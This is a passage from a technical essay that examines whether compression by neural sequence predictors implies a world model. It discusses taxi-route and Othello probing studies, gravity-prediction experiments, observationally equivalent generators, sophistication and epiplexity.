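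Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. In their merging test, they take two histories that lead to the same state and check whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. They call this test "compression", in a different sense from the one used here. In their separation test, they take two histories that lead to different states and check whether the network finds the continuations that only one of the states allows.

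They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. In the detour test, they replaced 75% of the network's chosen turns with random legal ones.

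| Training routes | Top choice legal | Probe finds intersection | Merging score | Separation score (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Altered shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 74% |

The 100% figures are rounded, and no network was perfect. Detours at just one turn in a hundred reduced the first network's share of valid routes from 99% to about two-thirds.

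Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to routes from the real map at the same rate as the network's errors, the map reconstructed from those routes stayed much closer to Manhattan. The network's errors were therefore not just random. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

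### A good map, badly read

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and came to a different conclusion. They could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network's next turn was the one that led from the new position to the destination. With randomly chosen intersections, the figure was 8%.

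The network also represents many of the streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection into the activations and gave the network a move, the correct next intersection became more active than any other for 76.6% of streets. This is evidence that the network uses a model that includes some of the dynamics, although nearly a quarter of the streets failed this strict test.

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the errors to a failure to locate the taxi on this map. The directions that encode the intersections overlap because thousands of them share a space of a few hundred dimensions. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, interference from another intersection can make an illegal turn look legal. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the training distribution but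 5.4% of the states in the routes used to reconstruct the map.

The merging test also creates difficult routes. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of histories, each pair ending at the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations encoded the correct intersection for both histories. When they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the merging score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on their detour test rose from 63% to 72%. So weak signals cause some of the failures, but more than a quarter of the detour routes still failed.

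These errors add very few bits to the training loss. If the network gives illegal moves a total probability of 5% in the rare long-distance states, that adds 0.074 bits in each such state, or about 0.00007 bits per token overall. Over the 4.7 billion tokens of random walks, the total is roughly 350,000 bits. As with the rare rule, correcting the errors would shorten an ideal code, but the improvement would be almost impossible to see in the loss.

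The reply's argument does not hold for the other two networks. By the same method, only 13% of intersections reached 90% accuracy in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17% in the one trained on the altered routes. Vafa and colleagues' trained probes did better on average, but both networks failed the merging, separation and detour tests. Random walks reach each intersection by many more routes, so confusing two intersections presumably hurts compression more.

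### How a network learns something new

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues turned to how networks extrapolate from small amounts of new data. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some functions rather than others when all of them fit the data. Their *inductive bias probe* tests whether a network's bias follows the generator's states.

For the walker, they give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1. They retrain the network on 100 sequences labelled according to the walker's position and record how it labels new sequences. They repeat this with 100 different datasets. The *respect-state* score is high if sequences that lead to the same position receive the same label. The *distinguish-state* score is high if sequences that lead to different positions receive different labels often enough across the datasets. Both scores are needed because a network that always answered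 0 would respect the state perfectly but never distinguish positions. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

The table gives the scores of networks first trained on next-token prediction, with untrained networks' scores in brackets. Like recurrent networks, Mamba and Mamba-2 carry a state of fixed size from one token to the next.

| Architecture | Walker: respect | Walker: distinguish | Othello: respect | Othello: distinguish |
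|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.80 (0.99) |
| LSTM | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.61 (0.68) |
| Transformer | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.84) |
| Mamba | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.93) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.86 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.90) |

The transformer had the lowest scores of the five trained networks on the walker, as one might expect, since it is the only architecture that doesn't have to carry the state forward. All the networks did better on lines with fewer positions.

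### Grouping by legal moves

To find out what the networks were using instead of the state, Vafa and colleagues divided the pairs of different states into those with the same legal next tokens and those with different ones. On both the walker and Othello, every architecture was worse at distinguishing states with the same legal next tokens. The transformer's scores on Othello were 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for the others. When the researchers retrained a Mamba network to output the Othello board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves.

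This might happen because some states can be merged without adding any bits on the next token. If every legal move is equally likely, two states with the same legal moves have the same next-token distribution, so the divergence between them is zero. Grouping the walker's positions by legal moves puts 2, 3 and 4 together, as in the first row of the table on merging states.

But the networks did not merge these states completely. For pairs of walker positions with the same legal moves, the transformer's distinguish-state score was still 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the other pairs. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the taxi network, which they call *affordance packing*. In 91% of cases, an intersection's direction was closer to the average for its own set of legal moves than to the average for any other set. The network could still tell the intersections apart, and when it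 confused two of them, the grouping made an illegal turn less likely because a turn that was legal at one was usually legal at the other.

During training, a smaller network's directions encoded the legal moves, which affect the next token, before they reliably distinguished individual intersections. Grouping intersections by legal moves is therefore compatible with having a map, and may be a stage in learning one.

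### Does a failed transfer show that the model is missing?

Retraining tests whether a network can easily learn new functions of a state, which requires more than encoding the state. Suppose a network encodes the walker's position as a single number from 1 to 5, and the random labels are 1 for positions 2 and 5 and 0 for the rest. No single threshold on that number separates the two labels, so the network has to learn a new feature from 100 examples. It could fail even if the walker's position can be decoded perfectly and the network's predictions depend on it.

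Vafa and colleagues would reply that people want to use these networks for new tasks, so how they extrapolate is what matters. They also point out that a standard probe can't show which variables a network relies on. This is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't make a low score evidence that the network lacks the state.

Their own transfer experiments support the objection. They trained networks to predict from an Othello game whether black or white had more discs on the board. A transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started untrained. It also did better on two other tasks that depended only on the board. Yet next-token training had left its respect-state score on Othello almost unchanged and lowered its distinguish-state score. The probe therefore failed to detect knowledge that was clearly useful for tasks about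 the board.

Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better probe scores transfer better. They divide the respect-state score by one minus the distinguish-state score, and report that this ratio's correlations with accuracy on the three tasks are 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without giving the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so a higher ratio went with worse transfer. One untrained recurrent network, whose ratio is far higher than the others', accounts for much of the largest correlation, but all three stay negative without it. The Othello scores also come from only 210 openings, which all play the same ten moves in different orders, so the probe results for Othello are weak evidence about what the networks have learned.

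### Five laws of gravity

In the best-known experiment of the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and recorded their planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. When predicting one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the previous position.

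R² can be this high even when the code is far from its shortest possible length. Each bin is about 0.014 astronomical units (AU) wide, where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A predictor that always split its probability equally among four neighbouring bins, including the correct one, would still have an R² above 0.9999, because the orbits are so much larger than the bins. But it would need two more bits per coordinate than a predictor that put all its probability on the correct bin.

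To see whether the network had learned Newton's law, the researchers retrained it to output the gravitational force on a planet. For our solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the recorded points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then retrained it on thousands of simulated systems. To describe its predictions, they used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples gave five different formulas. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. None was Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance.

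Vafa and colleagues take this to show that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the predictions of one retrained network on five random sets of 1,000 points. If those predictions follow no simple law, the search will fit different chance patterns in each set. So the five formulas are good evidence that the network predicts force badly, but much weaker evidence that it uses five laws.

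### Do the orbits reveal the masses?

A planet's mass hardly affects its path. The force on a planet of mass m at distance r from a star of mass M is GMm/r², where G is the gravitational constant, but its acceleration is the force divided by m:

$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{GMm}{r^2} = \frac{GM}{r^2}.$$

The planet's mass cancels out of its equation of motion. In principle, the mass could still affect the positions through the planet's pull on the star and on other planets, but the simulation leaves out the pull between planets and treats the star's motion as negligible. Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 AU, a third of a bin. So knowing the planet's mass saves practically no bits, and a network can't work out the force from positions alone, however well it has modelled them. The "oracle" that recovered Newton's law in the same test had the true masses as input.

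This objection is sound, but the missing masses can't be the whole explanation. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which cancels the masses, and the network still did badly. They also trained a second transformer on ten million pairs of bodies with similar masses, described relative to their common centre of mass. Both masses can in principle be recovered from such data, because the ratio of the bodies' distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the total. The researchers made this test easier by showing the network two correct answers from each orbit, but symbolic regression again gave a wrong force law, with force proportional to m₁/e^r.

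### What Newton adds to Kepler

A more basic objection is that predicting the data doesn't require a force law. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Kepler's laws give a planet's position at any time from the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse, its period and a starting point. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation. On such data, Newton's law gives exactly the same positions, so replacing one description with the other saves no bits.

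One regularity connects the planets of a system. By Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's size, with the same constant for every planet around a given star. The simulated systems have 5.5 planets on average, so a predictor that gets the constant from one planet can use it to calculate the periods of the other 4.5. If each period takes ten bits to state, the law saves 45 bits in a sequence of 2,000 coordinates, or about 0.02 bits per token. That is 400 times as much as the rare rule saves, but the law still doesn't involve force.

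In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks learn such a description. They first identified a problem with the 7,000 bins, which is that a transformer initially treats neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols and has to learn from the data that they are close together. In the released network, the best linear readout of a bin's location from its learned vector had an R² of only 0.86, so a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't calculate distances, let alone forces, from such imprecise locations. This slightly overstates the problem, because later layers may recover the location nonlinearly, and the accurate predictions suggest that they recover much of it.

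They then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the earlier positions so that small errors would not build up. The amount of history that a network could see made a large difference to what a linear probe found:

| Positions visible to the network | R² for the ellipse's parameters | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

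The network apparently fits an ellipse and continues it when given a long history, but it represents the force when given only two positions. The experiment avoids the problem of unknown masses because every orbit has the same value of GM and the planet's own mass doesn't affect its orbit.

The second result is less surprising than it looks. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

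$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where a is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the acceleration is what a network has to add to them. A network that sees only two positions and predicts the third correctly must have calculated something very close to the force. But the network with the longer history predicted better, so restricting it to two positions brought it closer to Newton at the cost of a longer code.

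Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept next-token prediction and the 7,000 bins but also trained the network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The network's long forecasts improved, even though it generated them by next-token prediction alone. However, the team also found that a better readout of a physical quantity does not automatically improve long-range forecasts. A network's score on a force test may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it can continue an orbit.

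Liu suggests in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* training networks on a wider range of physical systems. Ellipses are enough for a single planet, but they fail for chaotic systems, such as three bodies of similar mass. If the training data contained many such systems, a network that could only continue ellipses would make large errors on them, and using Newton's law would start to save bits.

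## Is the best compressor a model of the generator?

A shorter code can bring a network closer to the generator, as it does if the network saves bits by using Newton's law. But two different generators can produce exactly the same data, and then codelength can't be used to distinguish them. A learner with limited computing power may also predict best with a description that has little in common with the generator's rules. Both possibilities count against Premise 3, which is that a shorter code always brings a network closer to the generator, so that the shortest code would describe the generator itself.

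### Two boxes with the same records

Suppose a sealed box has a red lamp and a green lamp, and somebody notes once a minute which of them are lit. In one design, red causes green: a fair coin decides whether red lights, and green then lights with probability 0.9 if red is on and 0.3 if it is off. In the other design, green causes red: green lights with probability 0.6, and red then lights with probability 0.75 if green is on and 0.125 if it is off. Both designs give these joint probabilities:

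| | Green on | Green off |
|---|---|---|
| Red on | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Red off | 0.15 | 0.35 |

In the first box, the red lamp takes 1 bit per minute to encode, and the green lamp takes another 0.675 bits once red is known. In the second, green takes 0.971 bits, and red takes another 0.704 once green is known. Both totals are 1.675 bits, and they must be equal because the two boxes give every possible record the same probability. Generators that assign the same probability to every record are *observationally equivalent*.

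The two boxes behave differently once somebody intervenes. If a technician wires the green lamp permanently on, the red lamp still lights half the time in the first box, but 75% of the time in the second.

A network trained on these records would not show which lamp is the cause either. If each record lists red before green, the network predicts them in that order, so it learns how often red lights and how green depends on red, even if green is the cause.

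A two-part code could break the tie, because the fractions describing one box may take a few bits less than those for the other. Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf proposed in 2010 that such differences are evidence about causal direction, assuming that a cause's frequency is set independently of how the effect responds to it. This may help when the difference is large, but for the lamps it is a few bits, doesn't grow with the amount of data, and depends on how the code writes fractions.

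### Hidden states that the data leave open

Hidden states raise the same problem. Suppose a machine has one part that wears out. Each day's record shows whether the part worked or failed, and the owner replaces a failed part overnight. In one world, the factory makes equal numbers of sturdy and flimsy parts. A sturdy part survives each day with probability 0.9, and a flimsy one with probability 0.5. In the other world, all new parts are alike. Each day, a part that is not yet "run in" stays that way with probability 0.5, becomes run in with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.3. Once run in, it survives each day with probability 0.9.

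In the first world, the chance that a part survives t days is

$$\tfrac12(0.9)^t + \tfrac12(0.5)^t.$$

In the second world, a part is still new after t days with probability 0.5^t, and has been run in and is still working with probability ½(0.9^t − 0.5^t). Its total chance of surviving t days is therefore ½(0.9^t + 0.5^t), the same as in the first world: 70% for one day and 53% for two. Since every replacement starts the process again, the two worlds give every record the same probability. But an inspector who could pick out the sturdy parts would raise first-day survival to 90% in the first world and make no difference in the second.

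A probe can't distinguish between these worlds. After any record, the probability in the second world that the current part is new is exactly twice the probability in the first world that it is flimsy. So if a linear probe can recover one of these probabilities from a network's activations, a linear probe can recover the other equally well. A researcher who knew only about the first world would report that the network tracks two kinds of part.

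*On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) calls two hidden Markov models output equivalent if every finite sequence of tokens has the same probability under both. The machine is an awkward case because its two kinds of working state look identical in the record. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) studies models with such a pair of states and works out which other models of the smallest possible size are equivalent to a given one. Sometimes the only equivalent models are those that rename the states.

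This kind of ambiguity is the exception when the number of hidden states is fixed. *Generic identification of binary-valued hidden Markov processes* (2011) shows that for almost all models with d hidden states, the only equivalent models with d states are the d! relabellings of the original. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) gives conditions under which the probabilities of three consecutive observations determine the model, again up to relabelling. Results like these could apply if sturdy parts also hummed more quietly and the record included that noise.

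But a learner usually doesn't know the number of states, and *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) points out that a model with more states can always produce the same observations. A preference for short descriptions rules out these larger models, but it favors the true generator only if the generator has no superfluous states. If the factory made three kinds of part and two of them wore out in the same way, the shortest code would describe two kinds.

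### Separating structure from noise

Even if only one generator fits, the shortest code describes both the generator and the chance details of the particular data, such as which way the walker happened to step. Kolmogorov looked for a way to separate the two, and *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) traces how his idea became the measure that Moshe Koppel and Henri Atlan called *sophistication*.

In this theory, the model of a string x is a set S of strings that contains x. The second part of the code gives the position of x in a list of the set, which takes log₂|S| bits. One version of sophistication is the length of the shortest program for a set in which x is a typical member:

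$$\min_{S \ni x}\{K(S) : K(x \mid S) > \log_2|S| - c\}.$$

The condition means that, given S, no description of x is shorter than its position in the list by c bits or more. For a record of coin tosses, S can be the set of all strings of that length, so the sophistication is close to zero. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones also has almost no sophistication, because a very short program describes the set that contains only that string. For a walk with truly random steps, S can be the set of all legal walks of the same length that stand at an end equally often. These walks are all equally likely, so the actual one is typical. Describing the set takes perhaps a few hundred bits, which specify the walls but not the random steps.

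This is close to what premise 3 needs, but nobody can calculate it. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) notes that an algorithm can produce better and better upper bounds on the underlying quantities, but an observer can never know when the bounds have stopped improving. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) explains that constructing them essentially requires uncomputable processes. A theorem of Chaitin's also implies that nobody can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain limit. Finzi and colleagues put this limit at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines.

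The measure is also sensitive to the choice of c. According to *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), slightly increasing c can reduce a string's sophistication from almost the string's full length to a constant. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) discusses a more robust version, which adds c as a penalty.

The worst problem for learning is that sophistication assumes unlimited computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2025) gives the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can generate them by listing every string and keeping those that pass the check, so by this measure they have little structure, even though no real learner could use that program to predict the next theorem.

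Simply adding a time limit to the definition doesn't work. Koppel's version requires the model part to be a program that always halts, so a general interpreter, which can run any program, doesn't qualify. But an interpreter with a timeout always halts, so it can serve as the model for every string, with the string's own short program as the data. Finzi and colleagues show that every string would then have the same small sophistication.

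### Epiplexity

Their alternative starts from a probability distribution over whole datasets, X, and considers only programs that can calculate and sample probabilities within a time limit T. P* is the program among these that gives the shortest two-part code on average:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

The length of this program, |P*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data, S_T. The expected length of the data encoded with it is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with that much time can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. For 10 million tokens of the walk, the best program is presumably close to the five-state automaton, so the epiplexity would be about a hundred bits and the time-bounded entropy would be 14.05 million bits.

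Pseudorandom data show how far this can be from a description of the generator. A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a much longer output of n bits. No polynomial-time test (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n) can distinguish this output from coin tosses, except with a negligible advantage ε. The existence of such programs is an unproven assumption on which modern cryptography depends. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a polynomial-time observer,

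$$H_T > n - 2 - n\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad S_T \le c + n\varepsilon,$$

where c is a constant. The output has only k bits of true randomness and comes from a short program, but the observer finds almost n bits of noise and almost no structure.

A fast program P saves at least t bits on a string of length n if it gives the string a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to one, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can have a probability that high, and a truly random string is among them with probability at most 2^−t. If P gave pseudorandom strings such a high probability noticeably more often, checking P's probability would distinguish pseudorandom strings from coin tosses, which is impossible by assumption. Adding up these limits for every t gives an average saving of at most 1 + nε bits, so H_T is nearly n. A trivial program that treats all strings as equally likely already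 achieves a total of n plus a constant, so S_T is very small.

The theorem concerns an average over seeds. For one fixed output, the generator with the right seed written into it is a short, fast program that produces that output. But a learner would have to find the seed, and a 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

Data that satisfy premise 1 can still contain regularity that no feasible learner could find, and simulated data often do. Researchers who simulate a walk normally take its random choices from a pseudorandom generator. The software library JAX, for example, makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. The simulation program and its seed might take some thousands of bits and would reproduce all 10 million tokens exactly, but a network that knows the walls perfectly still needs 14.05 million bits. Nobody concludes from this that the network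 has failed to model the walker. People use "the generator" to mean the walls and the fair choices, not the cipher. So the usual notion of a generator already excludes whatever no feasible learner could predict.

### Rules of equal length

Finzi and colleagues compared several *elementary cellular automata*, which are very short generators. Each is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. These three values can combine in eight ways, so eight bits specify the whole rule. They trained networks to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, and estimated the two quantities for 100 million tokens of output.

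| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic and easy to reverse | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | Maximal | None |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

The length of the generator therefore indicates very little about how much a network will learn from its output. Estimates of how much the network learns are also approximate. Finzi and colleagues used both the prequential method and *requential coding*, in which a student network trains on data sampled from a teacher network. The requential code only has to encode the difference between the two networks' predictions, so it describes the student without transmitting the real data. Prequential estimates were usually several times larger, but the two methods tended to rank datasets in the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than any estimate in bits.

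### Working backwards from the data

A network can learn more than the generator contains through *induction*, in which it has to infer something that the generator had from the start. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's example of a detective story, in which the reader has to work out who committed the murder. The author didn't need to solve the crime, perhaps because they chose the murderer first.

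In the first experiment by Finzi and colleagues, the generator applied rule 30 four times to a random row of 32 cells. The network saw the starting row with the first h cells removed and had to predict the final row. For each h from 0 to 5, the loss on the final row converged to h bits, which is the theoretical minimum because the missing cells could be filled in 2^h equally likely ways. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, and epiplexity grew too. Finzi and colleagues say this is consistent with a network that runs every possible starting row (32 when h is 5) through the rule and discards those that conflict with the cells of the final row revealed so far. Such a network would do more than the generator, which only applies the rule to one row and deletes some cells.

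In the second experiment, the generator drew a random table of transition probabilities for eight symbols and used it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The network received the sequence and the table, with the probabilities for h of the symbols removed. To predict well, it had to use the probabilities it was given and estimate the others from which symbols followed which. This took no search, unlike the first experiment, but the estimation was again something the generator didn't have to do. For every h between 0 and 8, the final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that both uses the given probabilities and estimates the missing ones. The networks first learned to use the given probabilities and later learned to estimate the rest. Epiplexity was higher when the network received part of the table than when it received all or none of it.

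Neither experiment is evidence against world models in neural networks. A network that estimates the missing probabilities has information about the generator's hidden variables, as does a network that tracks beliefs about a hidden state. It has also learned how to infer those variables from the data. A description of the generator alone wouldn't be enough to predict the data efficiently.

The order in which a network predicts the same data can affect what it learns. For an unlimited predictor, encoding X and then Y takes as many bits as encoding Y and then X, as it did for the lamps. Finzi and colleagues prove that this equality can fail for a polynomial-time observer, and they trained networks on chess games in both orders. Working out the final board from the moves is easy, but recovering the moves from the board is hard. With enough computation, the networks that saw the board first had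 higher time-bounded entropy, meaning a longer code for the data, and higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, they were significantly better than the moves-first networks at judging which side was ahead, and about as good at chess puzzles.

### Moving objects

*Emergence* is a more serious problem for premise 3, because the learner may replace the generator's rules with different ones. In the Game of Life, eighteen bits specify the whole rule. Each bit gives a cell's next state for one combination of its present state (live or dead) and its number of live neighbours (0 to 8). A *glider* is a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. On a grid of a million cells, running the rule for 400 steps takes 400 million updates. Somebody who knows about gliders can predict at once that an undisturbed one will have moved 100 cells. But a catalogue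 of gliders and other such objects, with the results of their collisions, takes far more than eighteen bits.

Finzi and colleagues looked for this trade-off with rule 54, which also produces gliders. They trained some networks to predict the state after 64 steps directly, and others to write out intermediate states first, in 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages. With little computation, direct prediction gave the shortest total code, and its epiplexity rose as computation increased. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the 16-stage networks did better, and both the total codelength and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. The 2-, 4- and 8-stage networks never had an advantage.

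According to Finzi and colleagues, this is probably because the 16-stage networks had learned to run the rule, while the direct ones had learned about gliders and their collisions. Each of the 16 stages covers four steps, so a cell's new value depends on nine earlier cells, which can form 512 patterns. With eight stages, each covers eight steps and the new value depends on 17 cells, which can form 131,072 patterns, so the four-step stages are much easier to learn.

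This is good evidence that the best description depends on the learner's resources, and that the generator's rule can be the best description for one learner and useless to another. The evidence that the networks learned gliders is weaker, because it comes from codelengths rather than the networks' activations. A long description might contain gliders, or it might contain thousands of local rules that nobody would call objects. Finzi and colleagues also expect the sudden drop to be unusual. They think more computation will normally reveal more structure in natural data, because no learner has nearly enough computation to simulate the underlying physics.

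### Is a coarser model still a world model?

Defenders of the inference can accept all this and say that a model of gliders is a model of the world at a coarser level. Kepler's ellipses model planetary motion without including forces. Even with unlimited computation, one dataset can support descriptions at several levels. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* gives the example of a picture made of coloured patches, for which one adequate statistic captures the image and the intended colours while another captures only the image.

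I find no general objection to this reply, provided the coarser level has states and dynamics of its own.

Gliders meet that condition because a glider's position, direction and phase in its four-step cycle determine where it will be later, unless it collides with something. A researcher could probe a network for the glider's position, overwrite it, and check whether the network's predictions change to match. All three senses of "contains a model" therefore apply to gliders as well as to cells.

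Other regularities don't meet the condition. Finzi and colleagues trained a network on the Lorenz system, three simple equations whose solutions are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. The network received the starting point to 10 bits per coordinate and had to predict the state so far ahead that small errors had grown by a factor of about 10¹³. Its loss and epiplexity were almost the same as when it didn't see the starting point. It still learned the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time, and roughly how often the system visits each part. This is knowledge about the system, but it includes no dynamics at any level, so it can be at most a predictive match.

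The reply also becomes trivial if people choose the level after seeing what the network has learned. Any compressor captures some regularity, so a list of local rules could then count as a model of a world made of those rules. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) avoids this by distinguishing the information that an agent's state carries about a specified hidden variable of its environment from the epiplexity that researchers can report without access to such a variable. High epiplexity doesn't establish that the agent's state carries much information about the hidden variable. To claim a coarser world model, researchers need to name its states in advance and then look for them.

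A coarser model also predicts the effects of fewer changes. Somebody who knows only about gliders can predict what happens if a glider starts in a different place. But suppose the rule changes, so that a dead cell comes alive with two live neighbours instead of three. Knowing about gliders no longer helps, while somebody who knows the rule can make the same change to it and run the new version.

Premise 3 therefore needs two qualifications. A short code reflects only the regularities that the learner can exploit with its data and computing power, and every generator that would have produced the same data with the same probabilities shares those regularities. If the code is close to the shortest that the learner could achieve, this supports the claim that the network has captured the predictable structure available to it, but doesn't identify which of these generators produced the data. For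 the machine with the worn part, the network would predict the right chance of failure after each record, but its predictions wouldn't show whether parts differ when they leave the factory or toughen with use.
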